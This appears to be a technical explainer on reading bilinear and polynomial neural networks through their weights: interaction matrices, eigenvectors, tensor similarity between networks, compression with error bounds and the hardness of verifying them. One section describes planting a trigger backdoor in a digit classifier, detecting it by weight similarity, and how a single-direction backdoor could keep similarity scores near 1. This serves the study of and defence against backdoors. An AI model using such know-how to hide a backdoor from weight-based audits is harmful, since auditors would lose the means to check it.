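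Two attention heads can make the answer for an animal depend on a colour. The first gives "blue" a very high attention score but copies nothing from it, so it adds almost nothing to the output when "blue" is present. When "blue" is absent, it attends to the animal and raises "yes" for cat and "no" for dog. The second head does the same with "red", but raises "no" for cat and "yes" for dog. Someone who looked only at the entries for "cat" would find one head raising "yes" and the other raising "no", and could not tell which applies without the entry for the colour.

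Softmax proportions are positive and sum to one, so a head's contribution to token $c$ always lies between the smallest and largest entries in row $c$ of its OV table. Summing these limits over the heads and adding the entry of $D$ gives sound bounds on the score of $c$ for every prompt that ends in $b$. The bounds may be loose because they ignore the QK table.

Another option is to fix the attention proportions. Elhage and colleagues describe running the model once, recording the proportions, and treating them as constants, which makes the output linear in the tokens. The resulting formula is exact for the recorded prompt but does not hold for every input, because the proportions change with the prompt. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread freeze attention in the same way when they graph how a model's features influence one another. They list as a problem that these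 graphs leave out how the model computes its attention.

### Deriving the formula for a bilinear layer

Most transformers also have ordinary layers, whose activation functions stand in the way of multiplying out the weights. Many current language models use gated linear units there, which multiply two linear functions of the input elementwise after passing one of them through an activation function. A bilinear layer leaves out that activation function:

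$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A last matrix $P$ then combines the entries of $g(x)$ into the layer's outputs.

**One product.** Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the vectors in row $a$ of $W$ and $V$. Entry $a$ of $g(x)$ is a product of two numbers, and since a number equals its own transpose,

$$(w_a^Tx)(v_a^Tx)=(x^Tw_a)(v_a^Tx)=x^T(w_av_a^T)x.$$

The matrix $w_av_a^T$ holds a coefficient for every pair of input entries.

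**Any output.** Any output of the layer, or any weighted combination of outputs, is a sum of these products with coefficients $c_a$ that one can read from $P$. The sum is $x^TBx$, where $B=\sum_ac_aw_av_a^T$. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition* that this also covers the difference between two outputs, which determines a classifier's choice between two labels.

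**Symmetry.** Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $\tfrac12(B+B^T)$ and an antisymmetric part $A=\tfrac12(B-B^T)$, for which $A^T=-A$. Taking the transpose of the number $x^TAx$ gives

$$x^TAx=x^TA^Tx=-x^TAx,$$

so $x^TAx=0$ for every $x$, and the antisymmetric part never affects the output. What remains is the interaction matrix $Q=\tfrac12(B+B^T)$, and the output is $x^TQx$ for every real vector $x$. $Q$ is also the only symmetric matrix with this property, because the output at the unit vectors and at sums of two unit vectors determines all its entries. $W$ and $V$ are not unique in this way, since doubling one and halving the other changes nothing.

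**Biases.** If the layer computes $(Wx+b)\odot(Vx+c)$, append a 1 to the input, append $b$ to $W$ as an extra column and append $c$ to $V$ in the same way. The layer is then bilinear in the longer input $(x,1)$. Multiplying out shows what the biases add:

$$(Wx)\odot(Vx)+c\odot(Wx)+b\odot(Vx)+b\odot c.$$

Without biases the layer can only compute pairwise products. With them it can also compute linear terms and constants.

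**Eigenvectors.** A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ of length one. Writing $Q$ in terms of them gives

$$x^TQx=\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each term depends on the input along one direction only, and no term mixes two directions.

A small case shows all the steps. For $(2x_1+x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$ the vectors are $w=(2,1)$ and $v=(1,2)$, so

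$$wv^T=\begin{pmatrix}2&4\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&2.5\\2.5&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $2x_1^2+5x_1x_2+2x_2^2$. The 5 is the sum of the two off-diagonal entries, and it does not matter whether they are 4 and 1 or 2.5 and 2.5. The eigenvalues of $Q$ are 4.5, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-0.5$, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The output is therefore

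$$4.5\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-0.5\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

At $(3,1)$ the brackets give $7\times5=35$, and the two terms give $36-1=35$.

The eigenvalues also bound the output, which always lies between $-0.5\,\|x\|^2$ and $4.5\,\|x\|^2$ and reaches each limit along the matching eigenvector. Keeping only the larger term changes the output by the size of the term left out, which is 1 at $(3,1)$.

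Neither eigenvector is one of the original vectors $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$. The eigenvalues of a single product are $\tfrac12(w\cdot v\pm\|w\|\|v\|)$, which here gives $\tfrac12(4\pm5)$. A product of two non-parallel functions therefore always has one positive and one negative term.

$x^TQx$ is also a linear function of the products $x_ix_j$. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses this form, collecting the products in a matrix $xx^T$ and separating what stays fixed after training, like $Q$, from what changes with the input. A bilinear layer is therefore a linear layer applied to pairwise products, which is why much of the linear case carries over.

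The formula covers only networks with bilinear layers, so it matters whether these layers work well in practice. Pearce and colleagues compared them with SwiGLU, a gated layer common in current models, by training six-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and gradually removed the activation function from its gated layers during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept the activation function. Any formula derived this way describes the converted model, not the original TinyLlama.

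### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues test the eigenvectors mainly on small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), which they trained with random noise added to the images. Each network has a matrix that embeds the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a matrix that produces a score for each of the ten classes. Each class score is therefore a quadratic function of the pixels with its own interaction matrix. Each eigenvector of that matrix can be drawn as an image, with positive weights in one colour and negative weights in another.

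Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit are far from zero. For the digit 5, the two largest positive eigenvalues have eigenvectors that match the top horizontal stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two have eigenvectors that match the bottom part of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues match shapes that point to other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. For clothing, the eigenvectors respond to edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. The sign of an eigenvector has no meaning because its term is a square. The term is large when an image matches only the positive part of the eigenvector or only the negative part, and small when it matches both.

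Few of these terms are needed to classify the test images. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The loss shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. In the later experiments, keeping only a handful reduced accuracy by 0.01%. These results were measured on sample images. For any image, the full and shortened formulas differ by exactly the sum of the dropped terms, which can be large for an unusual image even when it rarely changes the label of a normal one.

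The patterns are also fairly stable across trained networks. Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared their top eigenvectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was between 0.8 and 0.9, and it was higher for larger networks. These values correspond to angles of about 26 to 37 degrees, so the patterns are similar but not identical. *Weight-based Decomposition* matched each eigenvector to its closest counterpart in another network of the same size and found a similarity of about 0.9 for roughly the top five. For the top eigenvectors, the similarity was 0.5 to 0.6 when the other network was ten times narrower. This supports the view that the patterns come from the task and not from the random starting weights. Certifying anything about a particular network still requires that network's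 own $Q$.

How readable the patterns are depends on training. Without added noise, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, which Pearce and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Test images would rarely reveal it, because digits almost never have ink at the edge. The researchers later used these weights to construct images that the network misclassifies. Adding noise during training removed most of the edge weights, while dropout, another common way of reducing overfitting, made little difference.

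*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) extracts interaction matrices from a layer trained on MNIST with a related activation function, and finds that the first few eigenvectors again matter far more than the rest. But this activation function signs and shrinks the product, so $x^TQx$ is no longer an exact formula for the layer's output.

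People interpret an eigenvector by looking at it, and their interpretation can be wrong. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels this, so calling the positive one a "1 detector" would be wrong. Pearce and colleagues also examined a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equal, and 5 scored highest because the negative terms reduced its score the least. The terms always add up to the layer's exact output, but one or two of them may not be enough to explain it.

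### Recovering a hidden labelling rule

The hidden-rule experiment compares such an explanation with a known answer. It uses a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023, in which a network sorts MNIST images into "true" and "false" and contestants have to work out the rule. An image is "true" if it has a high cosine similarity to one particular picture of a 1 or to the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers needed the original data and a hint about what to look for.

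Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network with biases on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two output scores. One positive eigenvalue was large and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector looks like the target image, and its squared term is large for images that match either the target or its negative. The bias sets a threshold. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seem to fit quirks of the training images, and they disappear with stronger regularisation.

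The result shows that an exact formula can reveal a rule without any input data, but the method has two limits. First, it does not apply to the network in the original challenge, which has ordinary activation functions, so the researchers recovered the rule from a network of their own. Second, that network does not compute exactly this rule. The rule uses cosine similarity, which does not depend on an image's brightness, but a quadratic formula's output approaches its constant term as any image fades towards black. If the constant term is not zero, the network therefore gives the same answer for very faint copies of the target and of any other digit, even though the rule tells them apart.

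### Language models and features learned from data

*Weight-based Decomposition* also studies a language model small enough for its weights to be read directly. The model has one attention layer and one bilinear layer, no biases or normalisation, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The diagonal of an interaction matrix, written in terms of tokens, gives the current token's effect on the next-token score through the bilinear layer. Adding the direct path gives a fuller table of which tokens follow which, with no approximation. The highest entries for "girl" include "named" and "who" as following tokens and "little" and "young" as preceding ones. An off-diagonal entry can pair the current token with an earlier token that one attention head copies. For predicting a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest entries for one head pair a verb such as "say" or "shout" with a comma or a colon. The attention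 proportions multiply these entries, so the effect of each pair in a given prompt depends on the other tokens in it.

Eigenvectors are harder to interpret in this model than in image classifiers because they can't be viewed as images. The paper instead lists the text that activates each eigenvector most, so the description no longer relies on the weights alone. For the word "swim", one eigenvector responds to stories about aquatic animals, and another combines "love to" with putting on clothes, probably because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

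In deeper models, a layer's inputs and outputs are vectors without obvious names, so Pearce and colleagues use names from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each recorded activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by looking at the text that activates them. The layer's weights and an output feature's direction determine that feature's interaction matrix, and multiplying the matrix by two input features gives the strength of their interaction.

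Their main example comes from a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters. One output feature is active on words like "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". The largest interactions that produce it pair a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature, and each has almost no effect alone. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Like the two squares in the squaring network above, their terms cancel when only one of the two inputs is present and add up to something large when both are. An approximation that uses only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation overall, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

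They also ran a broader test on that model and two larger ones trained on web text, with 162 and 335 million parameters. For features in a layer about two-thirds of the way through, a single eigenvector's output had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation on inputs where the feature was active. With two eigenvectors, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. This suggests that many features depend on only a few directions in the layer's input, but a correlation over sampled text does not bound the error on any particular input.

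The interaction matrix is exact for any given output direction, but here the direction came from data, and the choice of direction matters a lot. In a separate test on the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer, keeping its weights fixed and training each autoencoder for twice as long as the one before. Reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation for two-eigenvector approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

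## Carrying the formula through several layers and comparing whole networks

A second bilinear layer takes the first layer's outputs as its inputs, so it multiplies quadratic functions by one another and its own outputs have degree 4. Let $h_a(x)=x^TQ_ax$ be output $a$ of the first layer, and let $R$ be the interaction matrix of one output of the second. Substituting one formula into the other gives

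$$f(x)=\sum_{a,b}R_{ab}\,h_a(x)\,h_b(x)=\sum_{i,j,k,l}T_{ijkl}\,x_ix_jx_kx_l,\qquad T_{ijkl}=\sum_{a,b}R_{ab}(Q_a)_{ij}(Q_b)_{kl}.$$

Like the one-layer formula, this is exact for every real vector, but its size becomes a problem as layers are added. Each bilinear layer doubles the degree, so $L$ layers give a polynomial of degree $2^L$. With 512 inputs, a polynomial of degree 4 has about 2.9 billion coefficients for a single output. A third layer raises the degree to 8 and the count to about 120 quadrillion.

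Attention can also be made polynomial by removing softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use bilinear attention, in which the weight one position gives another is the product of two scores. Each score is the dot product of a query vector from one position and a key vector from the other, so it has degree 2 and the weight has degree 4. Multiplying the weight by the vector that the head copies gives degree 5, and two such layers give degree 25. The weights are not divided by their total, so each depends only on the vectors at its two positions, whereas a softmax weight depends on the whole prompt.

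### Storing the polynomial without expanding it

The formula for $T$ gives a compact way to store it. A tensor is an array with any number of indices (a matrix has two), and a tensor network represents a large tensor as several small ones joined by sums over shared indices. Here one copy of $R$ joins two copies of the first layer's tensor. A three-layer network becomes a tree with one copy of the top layer, two of the middle layer and four of the bottom layer. All copies of a layer are identical, so a computer needs to store each layer only once. Two layers made of three 512 by 512 matrices each take about 1.6 million numbers, compared with the 2.9 billion coefficients per output.

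In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) build networks of this kind, called χ-nets. They append a constant 1 to the input, as is done to include biases in a single layer, because real problems often depend on terms of degree lower than $2^L$.

The tree also makes it possible to compare two networks without expanding either. The inner product of two tensors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two-layer networks with tensors $T$ and $T'$, rearranging that sum gives

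$$\langle T,T'\rangle=\sum_{a,b,c,d}R_{ab}\,R'_{cd}\,G_{ac}\,G_{bd},\qquad G_{ac}=\sum_{i,j}(Q_a)_{ij}(Q'_c)_{ij}.$$

The sum over four input indices has split into two identical sums over two indices each. Each gives $G$, a Gram matrix containing the inner products between the first layer's outputs in one network and those in the other. With 512 outputs per layer, $G$ has 262,144 entries.

The same step works at every depth. Start with $G$ equal to the identity matrix, and for each layer, with matrices $W,V,P$ in one network and $W',V',P'$ in the other, replace $G$ by

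$$\tfrac12\,P\left[(WGW'^T)\odot(VGV'^T)+(WGV'^T)\odot(VGW'^T)\right]P'^T.$$

After the last layer, the inner product is the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$. Each layer takes a few matrix products, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the depth, while the number of coefficients grows much faster.

The second term in the bracket is needed because swapping $W$ and $V$ doesn't change the function. For example, a network with $W=(2,1)$ and $V=(1,2)$ computes $(2x_1+x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$, and so does the network with the two swapped. Comparing their matrices $wv^T$ entry by entry gives a cosine similarity of only $16/25=0.64$, although the functions are identical. With both terms, the inner product between the networks is $\tfrac12(16+25)=20.5$, the same as the inner product of each with itself, which makes the similarity 1.

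### When a score of 1 proves equality

Tensor similarity, as Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it, generalises this calculation. For two polynomials $f$ and $f'$ of degree $n$, average each weight tensor over all orderings of its input indices. The averaging does not change the function, since $x_ix_j=x_jx_i$. It does remove every difference between tensors that compute the same polynomial, because it splits each coefficient equally among the entries that contribute to it. So the averaged tensors $S$ and $S'$ are equal exactly when the polynomials are. The similarity is

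$$s=\frac{\langle S,S'\rangle}{\|S\|\,\|S'\|},$$

where $\|S\|$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Expanding a square gives

$$\left\|\frac{S}{\|S\|}-\frac{S'}{\|S'\|}\right\|^2=2-2s.$$

If $s=1$, the left side is zero, so $S=\lambda S'$ with $\lambda=\|S\|/\|S'\|$, and hence $f=\lambda f'$ on every input. Conversely, if $f=\lambda f'$ for a positive $\lambda$, then $S=\lambda S'$ and $s=1$. The factor $\lambda$ doesn't affect which label a classifier chooses, but it changes the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores.

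In deep networks, the recursion averages only within each layer, because averaging over all orderings would require the expanded tensor. This restriction, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe, weakens the guarantee. For example, one network can compute $x_1^2x_2^2$ by squaring each input in its first layer and multiplying the squares in its second, while another multiplies the inputs first and then squares the product. The tensor for $x_1^2$ has its only entry at position $(1,1)$, the tensor for $x_2^2$ has its only entry at $(2,2)$, and the tensor for $x_1x_2$ has entries only at $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The Gram matrix after the first layer is therefore zero, and the recursion gives a similarity of 0 even though the two networks compute the same function.

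A score of 1 from the recursion still proves that the functions are proportional, because proportional tensors compute proportional functions whichever orderings the recursion averages over. A low score from a deep network does not prove that the functions differ. For a single layer, the score is 1 exactly when the functions are proportional.

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, merging two neurons with the same incoming weights, and dropping disconnected neurons all leave a polynomial network's function unchanged. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree* (2026) proves that these are the only such changes for networks without biases whose activation is a generic polynomial of degree at least $10D^2-9D+4$, where $D$ is the size of the largest layer, counting the input but not the output. This minimum degree is 26 for $D=2$ and about 2.6 million for $D=512$.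 Squaring has degree 2, far below the minimum, and has further symmetries. For instance, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, which uses entirely different neurons. Matching up neurons is therefore not a reliable test of whether two bilinear networks compute the same function.

### The Gaussian average

Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $x_ix_jx_kx_l$ is then the number of ways to pair up the four indices so that each pair matches. Multiplying by $Q_{ij}Q'_{kl}$ and summing gives, for two quadratic functions,

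$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x^TQx)(x^TQ'x)\right]=2\,\mathrm{tr}(QQ')+\mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(Q'),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The weights alone thus determine the average product of two networks' outputs over infinitely many inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove the version for any degree, which sums over all pairings of $2n$ indices.

The Gaussian and plain similarities equal 1 in the same cases but can differ otherwise. For $4x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)^2$, the plain similarity is 0.71 and the Gaussian one is 0.58. The published recursion for bilinear layers includes the first term of the formula but omits the product of traces, so its scores are not exactly Gaussian averages.

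To test how much the choice of distribution matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small one-layer networks to find the second-highest of four numbers, with inputs from nine distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the measured similarity of outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, where the last number was always −10, because much of the network then had no influence on the answers.

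In the same experiment, the architecture alone limits accuracy. The networks had no biases, and $x^TQx$ is the same for $x$ and $-x$. The second-highest entry of $-x$ is in the same position as the third-highest entry of $x$, so a network must be wrong on at least one of the two inputs. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50% on any distribution that is symmetric about zero and has no ties. The trained networks plateaued at about 50%.

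### Detecting a hidden backdoor from the weights

A backdoor is a response that a network has been trained to give to a trigger absent from ordinary test data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put one into a one-layer bilinear classifier of house-number digits (the SVHN dataset). After normal training, they continued training on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 85% in training and 81% in testing.

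They then compared saved versions of the network from before and after the attack. The separation score is the average similarity between versions from the same period minus the average similarity between versions from different periods, so a larger score means the measure detects the attack more clearly.

| What the measure compares | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
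| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Whole weight tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensors for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best when the trigger is already known and hardly works otherwise. Tensor similarity needs no images, and restricting it to one output points to the attacked digit. But it does not reveal the diamond, it requires an earlier version of the network that is known to be clean, and there is no set threshold above which a score such as 0.24 should worry an auditor.

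Another experiment suggests that the measure does not simply react to any further training. The researchers taught a network the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time. Versions that had learned 9 stayed similar through an extra stage of training on the same data. When the researchers removed 9 from the training data, the tensor for 9 again resembled the ones from before the network had learned that digit.

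The tensor of a network trained to add two numbers modulo 113 kept changing long after the network answered the held-out pairs perfectly. The whole domain has only 12,769 pairs, so these later changes affected the margins between scores or the outputs on vectors that no pair of numbers produces. They would not matter for a claim that concerns only the correct answers on those pairs.

The largest test used a language model with 2.9 million parameters and only two layers, both bilinear attention. The researchers trained it on about 3.9 billion tokens and saved 101 versions during training. Measures based on outputs or raw weights mainly separated the earliest versions from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the model's handling of common word sequences kept changing for most of training. The calculation is therefore feasible for a small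 transformer, but the similarity scores do not show what the model learned at each transition.

### A similarity of 0.999996 and an output of zero

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present tensor similarity as a measure of global functional equivalence, which is right when the score is exactly 1. But two separately trained networks will practically never score exactly 1, and networks that score just below it can differ in behaviour more than one might expect.

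The network $f(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_{512}^2$ has 512 inputs, and $f'$ is the same network without the neuron for $x_1$. The plain similarity between them is $\sqrt{511/512}$, or 0.9990, and the Gaussian similarity is about 0.999996. But on an input that is zero everywhere except in $x_1$, $f'$ gives 0 and $f$ gives $x_1^2$, however large $x_1$ is. A backdoor that reacts to a single direction could likewise leave both similarities close to 1.

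The average does limit how common such inputs are. If both functions are scaled to have mean square 1 under the Gaussian, their mean squared difference is $2-2s$, and they differ by more than $t$ on at most a fraction $(2-2s)/t^2$ of Gaussian inputs. In the example, they differ by more than 0.1 on fewer than 0.08% of them. This bound does not apply to inputs found by searching for a bad one, because those are not drawn from the Gaussian.

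A worst-case bound requires a limit on the length of the input. Let $T$ and $T'$ be any two tensors that represent the networks, with $\tilde x=(1,x)$ as the input with its constant. Each output difference is a sum of entries of $T-T'$ multiplied by products of $n$ entries of $\tilde x$. The squares of those products add up to $\|\tilde x\|^{2n}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|\le\|T-T'\|\,(1+\|x\|^2)^{n/2}.$$

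The recursion gives the norm, because it computes each inner product in $\|T-T'\|^2=\langle T,T\rangle-2\langle T,T'\rangle+\langle T',T'\rangle$. The bound is also valid for deep networks, because it holds for any tensors that represent them. For the two versions of $x_1^2x_2^2$ it is valid but loose, since the bound is positive even though the true difference is zero.

In the example with the missing neuron, there are no constants and the norm of the difference is 1, so the bound is $\|x\|^2$, which inputs along $x_1$ reach. Usually the bound is far from tight, partly because it adds up disagreements in all directions, although one input cannot point in all of them at once. If the difference between two quadratics has 512 eigenvalues of equal size, the bound is about 23 times too large. For quadratics, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value gives the exact worst case, but for higher degrees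 the exact worst case is hard to compute in general.

The other reason is the exponent. The layer normalisation described earlier keeps GPT-2's vectors within a length of about 27.7 (before the learned scale and shift), so $1+\|x\|^2$ is at most 769. To guarantee that no score moves by more than 1 on such vectors, the norm of the difference would have to be below about 2 millionths for a degree-4 network and 3 trillionths for a degree-8 network.

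### Shortening a deep network with a known error

Dooms and colleagues use Gram matrices to compress a network. They first work from the input to the output, rewriting each layer so that its outputs correspond to perpendicular tensors of length one and passing the remaining factor on to the next layer. This step does not change the function the network computes. They then work back from the output, computing how much each direction between two layers contributes to the norm of the whole network's tensor, and drop the directions that contribute least. If they keep the error at each connection small enough, the compressed network's tensor differs from the original by at most a chosen fraction $\epsilon$ of its norm. The time grows with the fourth power of the layer width and the memory with the third, but memory runs out first in wide models.

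On a three-layer SVHN classifier of width 256, the whole-network method removed about 70% of the directions without losing any test accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The standard method, which simplifies each layer separately, found little to remove. By one measure of how many directions matter, it gave between 83 and 229 at the four connections, while the whole-network method gave between 2 and 13, so analysing each layer alone made the network look more complex than it is. Most of the weight in the first two layers involves the constant input, which makes those layers nearly linear.

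They leave a bound on the loss to future work, but the norm bound provides one. The usual classification loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score. With three layers, this is at most

$$2\,\epsilon\,\|T\|\,(1+\|x\|^2)^4.$$

For a 32 by 32 greyscale image with pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the last factor can reach 1.1 trillion. The bound holds, but it is almost certainly too large to be informative at any useful amount of compression.

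### Normalisation and the price in performance

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a deep network from growing or shrinking out of control, which matters more when each layer multiplies its inputs together. Most versions divide by a quantity that depends on the input, which a polynomial cannot do. Dooms and colleagues instead divide by an average length over a batch of training data. After training, this average is a fixed number, which they multiply into the neighbouring matrix, so the formula stays exact.

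Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide their language model's final vectors by a positive number that depends on the first token. This rescales all next-token scores by the same factor, so the polynomial still determines the highest-scoring token, but not the probabilities.

A similar argument covers the more common practice of dividing each vector $u$ by its length before a bilinear layer and adding the layer's output back to $u$. The result is $u+q(u)/\|u\|^2$, where $q$ is quadratic. Multiplying it by the positive number $\|u\|^2$ gives $\|u\|^2u+q(u)$, a polynomial of degree 3, and the next normalisation removes the extra factor. In a stack of such layers, a polynomial therefore determines exactly which output scores highest, but its degree triples with each layer instead of doubling. The argument assumes that the normalisation adds no small constant to the length and that the layers have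 no biases. It also fails for bilinear attention, which mixes positions whose vectors have different lengths and leaves odd powers of those lengths in the formula. These are not polynomials, because a length is a square root.

Giving up the usual activation functions costs some accuracy. Dooms and colleagues compared their networks with ReLU networks on SVHN:

| Layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU accuracy |
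|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

A linear model reaches only 23%. The accuracy differs from the baseline's by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points at every depth, although their abstract describes the two as equal. They also find that the ReLU networks keep improving with more passes over the same data, whereas χ-nets sometimes stop improving.

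The gap narrows with more data. In the language-model comparison by Pearce and colleagues described earlier, the SwiGLU model needed only 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. Those models replaced only the gated layers, so this does not show that a transformer can also do without softmax. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers with bilinear attention performed comparably to standard ones. They still call the restriction to polynomial networks their method's main limitation, which they say will matter most if such networks cannot match standard ones, because nobody would then have a reason to adopt them at scale.

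## Proving a property of the formula, and when that is intractable

A polynomial network's formula determines its output on every input, but a certificate usually concerns a property of the output, such as "the score for this label never falls below the score for that one". Deriving that property from the formula takes a separate computation, which is often quick for one bilinear layer, depending on the domain. For two layers it is NP-hard, so no fast method works for every two-layer network unless P equals NP.

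### Quadratics over a ball, a box and non-negative inputs

One output of a bilinear layer can be written as $x^TQx=\sum_i\lambda_i(v_i\cdot x)^2$, where $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix $Q$. If no eigenvalue is negative, the output is never negative. If some $\lambda_i$ is negative, the input $v_i$ is a counterexample with output $\lambda_i$. This test takes on the order of $n^3$ steps for $n$ inputs (Ahmadi, 2011, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis*), which is about 134 million for 512 inputs.

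Biases add linear terms, and so does moving the centre of the ball to a chosen input. Measured along the eigenvectors, the output is then $\sum_i(\lambda_iy_i^2+c_iy_i)$ plus a constant. If some eigenvalue is negative, the lowest point of a ball of radius $r$ lies on its surface, where Lagrange's condition gives $y_i=-c_i/(2(\lambda_i+\mu))$ for a single unknown number $\mu$. The length of $y$ must be $r$, so

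$$\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{4(\lambda_i+\mu)^2}=r^2.$$

For $\mu$ above $-\lambda_{\min}$, the left side decreases as $\mu$ grows, so bisection finds the solution. A degenerate case, where $c$ has no component along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, needs separate treatment. For a classifier with one bilinear layer, this method answers the standard robustness question of whether any vector in a ball around an image gets a different label. With ten classes, it takes nine such calculations, one for each other class.

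A box is a different matter. Suppose a graph has $n$ vertices, give vertex $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the output be

$$\sum_{\text{edges }ij}(x_i+x_j-2x_ix_j).$$

Each term equals $\tfrac12-\tfrac12(1-2x_i)(1-2x_j)$, so a bilinear layer with one neuron per edge computes the sum. The output is linear in each input separately, so for any one input, at least one of the moves to 0 or to 1 doesn't lower the output. Some corner of the box therefore attains the maximum. At a corner, each term is 1 if its edge joins a 0 to a 1, and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is the largest number of edges that a division of the vertices into two groups can cut. Finding it is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard.

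For a triangle the maximum output is 2. The exact maximum becomes hard to compute on a box, but eigenvalues still give a sound upper bound. With $z_i=1-2x_i$ the output is $\tfrac32-\tfrac12(z_1z_2+z_2z_3+z_1z_3)$. The quadratic form in brackets has smallest eigenvalue $-\tfrac12$, and the box lies inside a ball of radius $\sqrt3$, so the output is at most 2.25.

Proving a property only for non-negative inputs can also be intractable. The squaring network $g=4x_1x_2$ has eigenvalues 2 and −2 and equals −4 at $(1,-1)$, so it fails the eigenvalue test for never being negative. Yet $g$ is never negative when both inputs are at least zero, as pixel brightnesses and ReLU outputs are. Ahmadi reports that deciding whether $x^TQx\ge0$ for all non-negative $x$ is NP-hard. An easy sufficient condition is that $Q$ is the sum of a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a matrix with no negative entries.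 The network $g$ meets this condition because its $Q$ has no negative entries.

Some quadratics can still be minimized quickly on a box. *Treewidth and the complexity of box-constrained quadratic programs* (Del Pia and Khajavirad, 2026) lists several known cases: when $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues, when the number of inputs is fixed, and when the rank of $Q$ (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) is fixed. The paper adds a case based on the graph that joins two inputs whenever their product appears in the formula. If this graph has no cycles, finding the minimum takes about $n^2$ operations.

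That last case does not extend far, because the problem is already NP-hard at treewidth two, even with whole-number coefficients no larger than 5. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the problem is easy on graphs of any fixed treewidth. Verification often begins by enlarging a finite domain to the box around it, which can turn an easy problem like this one into a hard one.

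### Two bilinear layers can encode a number puzzle

Partition is a puzzle about a list of positive integers $a_1,\dots,a_n$: can one split them into two groups with equal sums? It is NP-complete. *Sum of Squares Basis Pursuit with Linear and Second Order Cone Programming* (2015) turns it into a question about a polynomial of degree 4:

$$p(x)=\sum_i(x_i^2-1)^2+\Big(\sum_ia_ix_i\Big)^2.$$

A network of two bilinear layers, each with $n+1$ neurons, can compute $p$. In the first layer, $n$ neurons multiply $x_i-1$ by $x_i+1$, and the last multiplies $\sum_ia_ix_i$ by the constant 1. The second layer squares all $n+1$ results and adds them.

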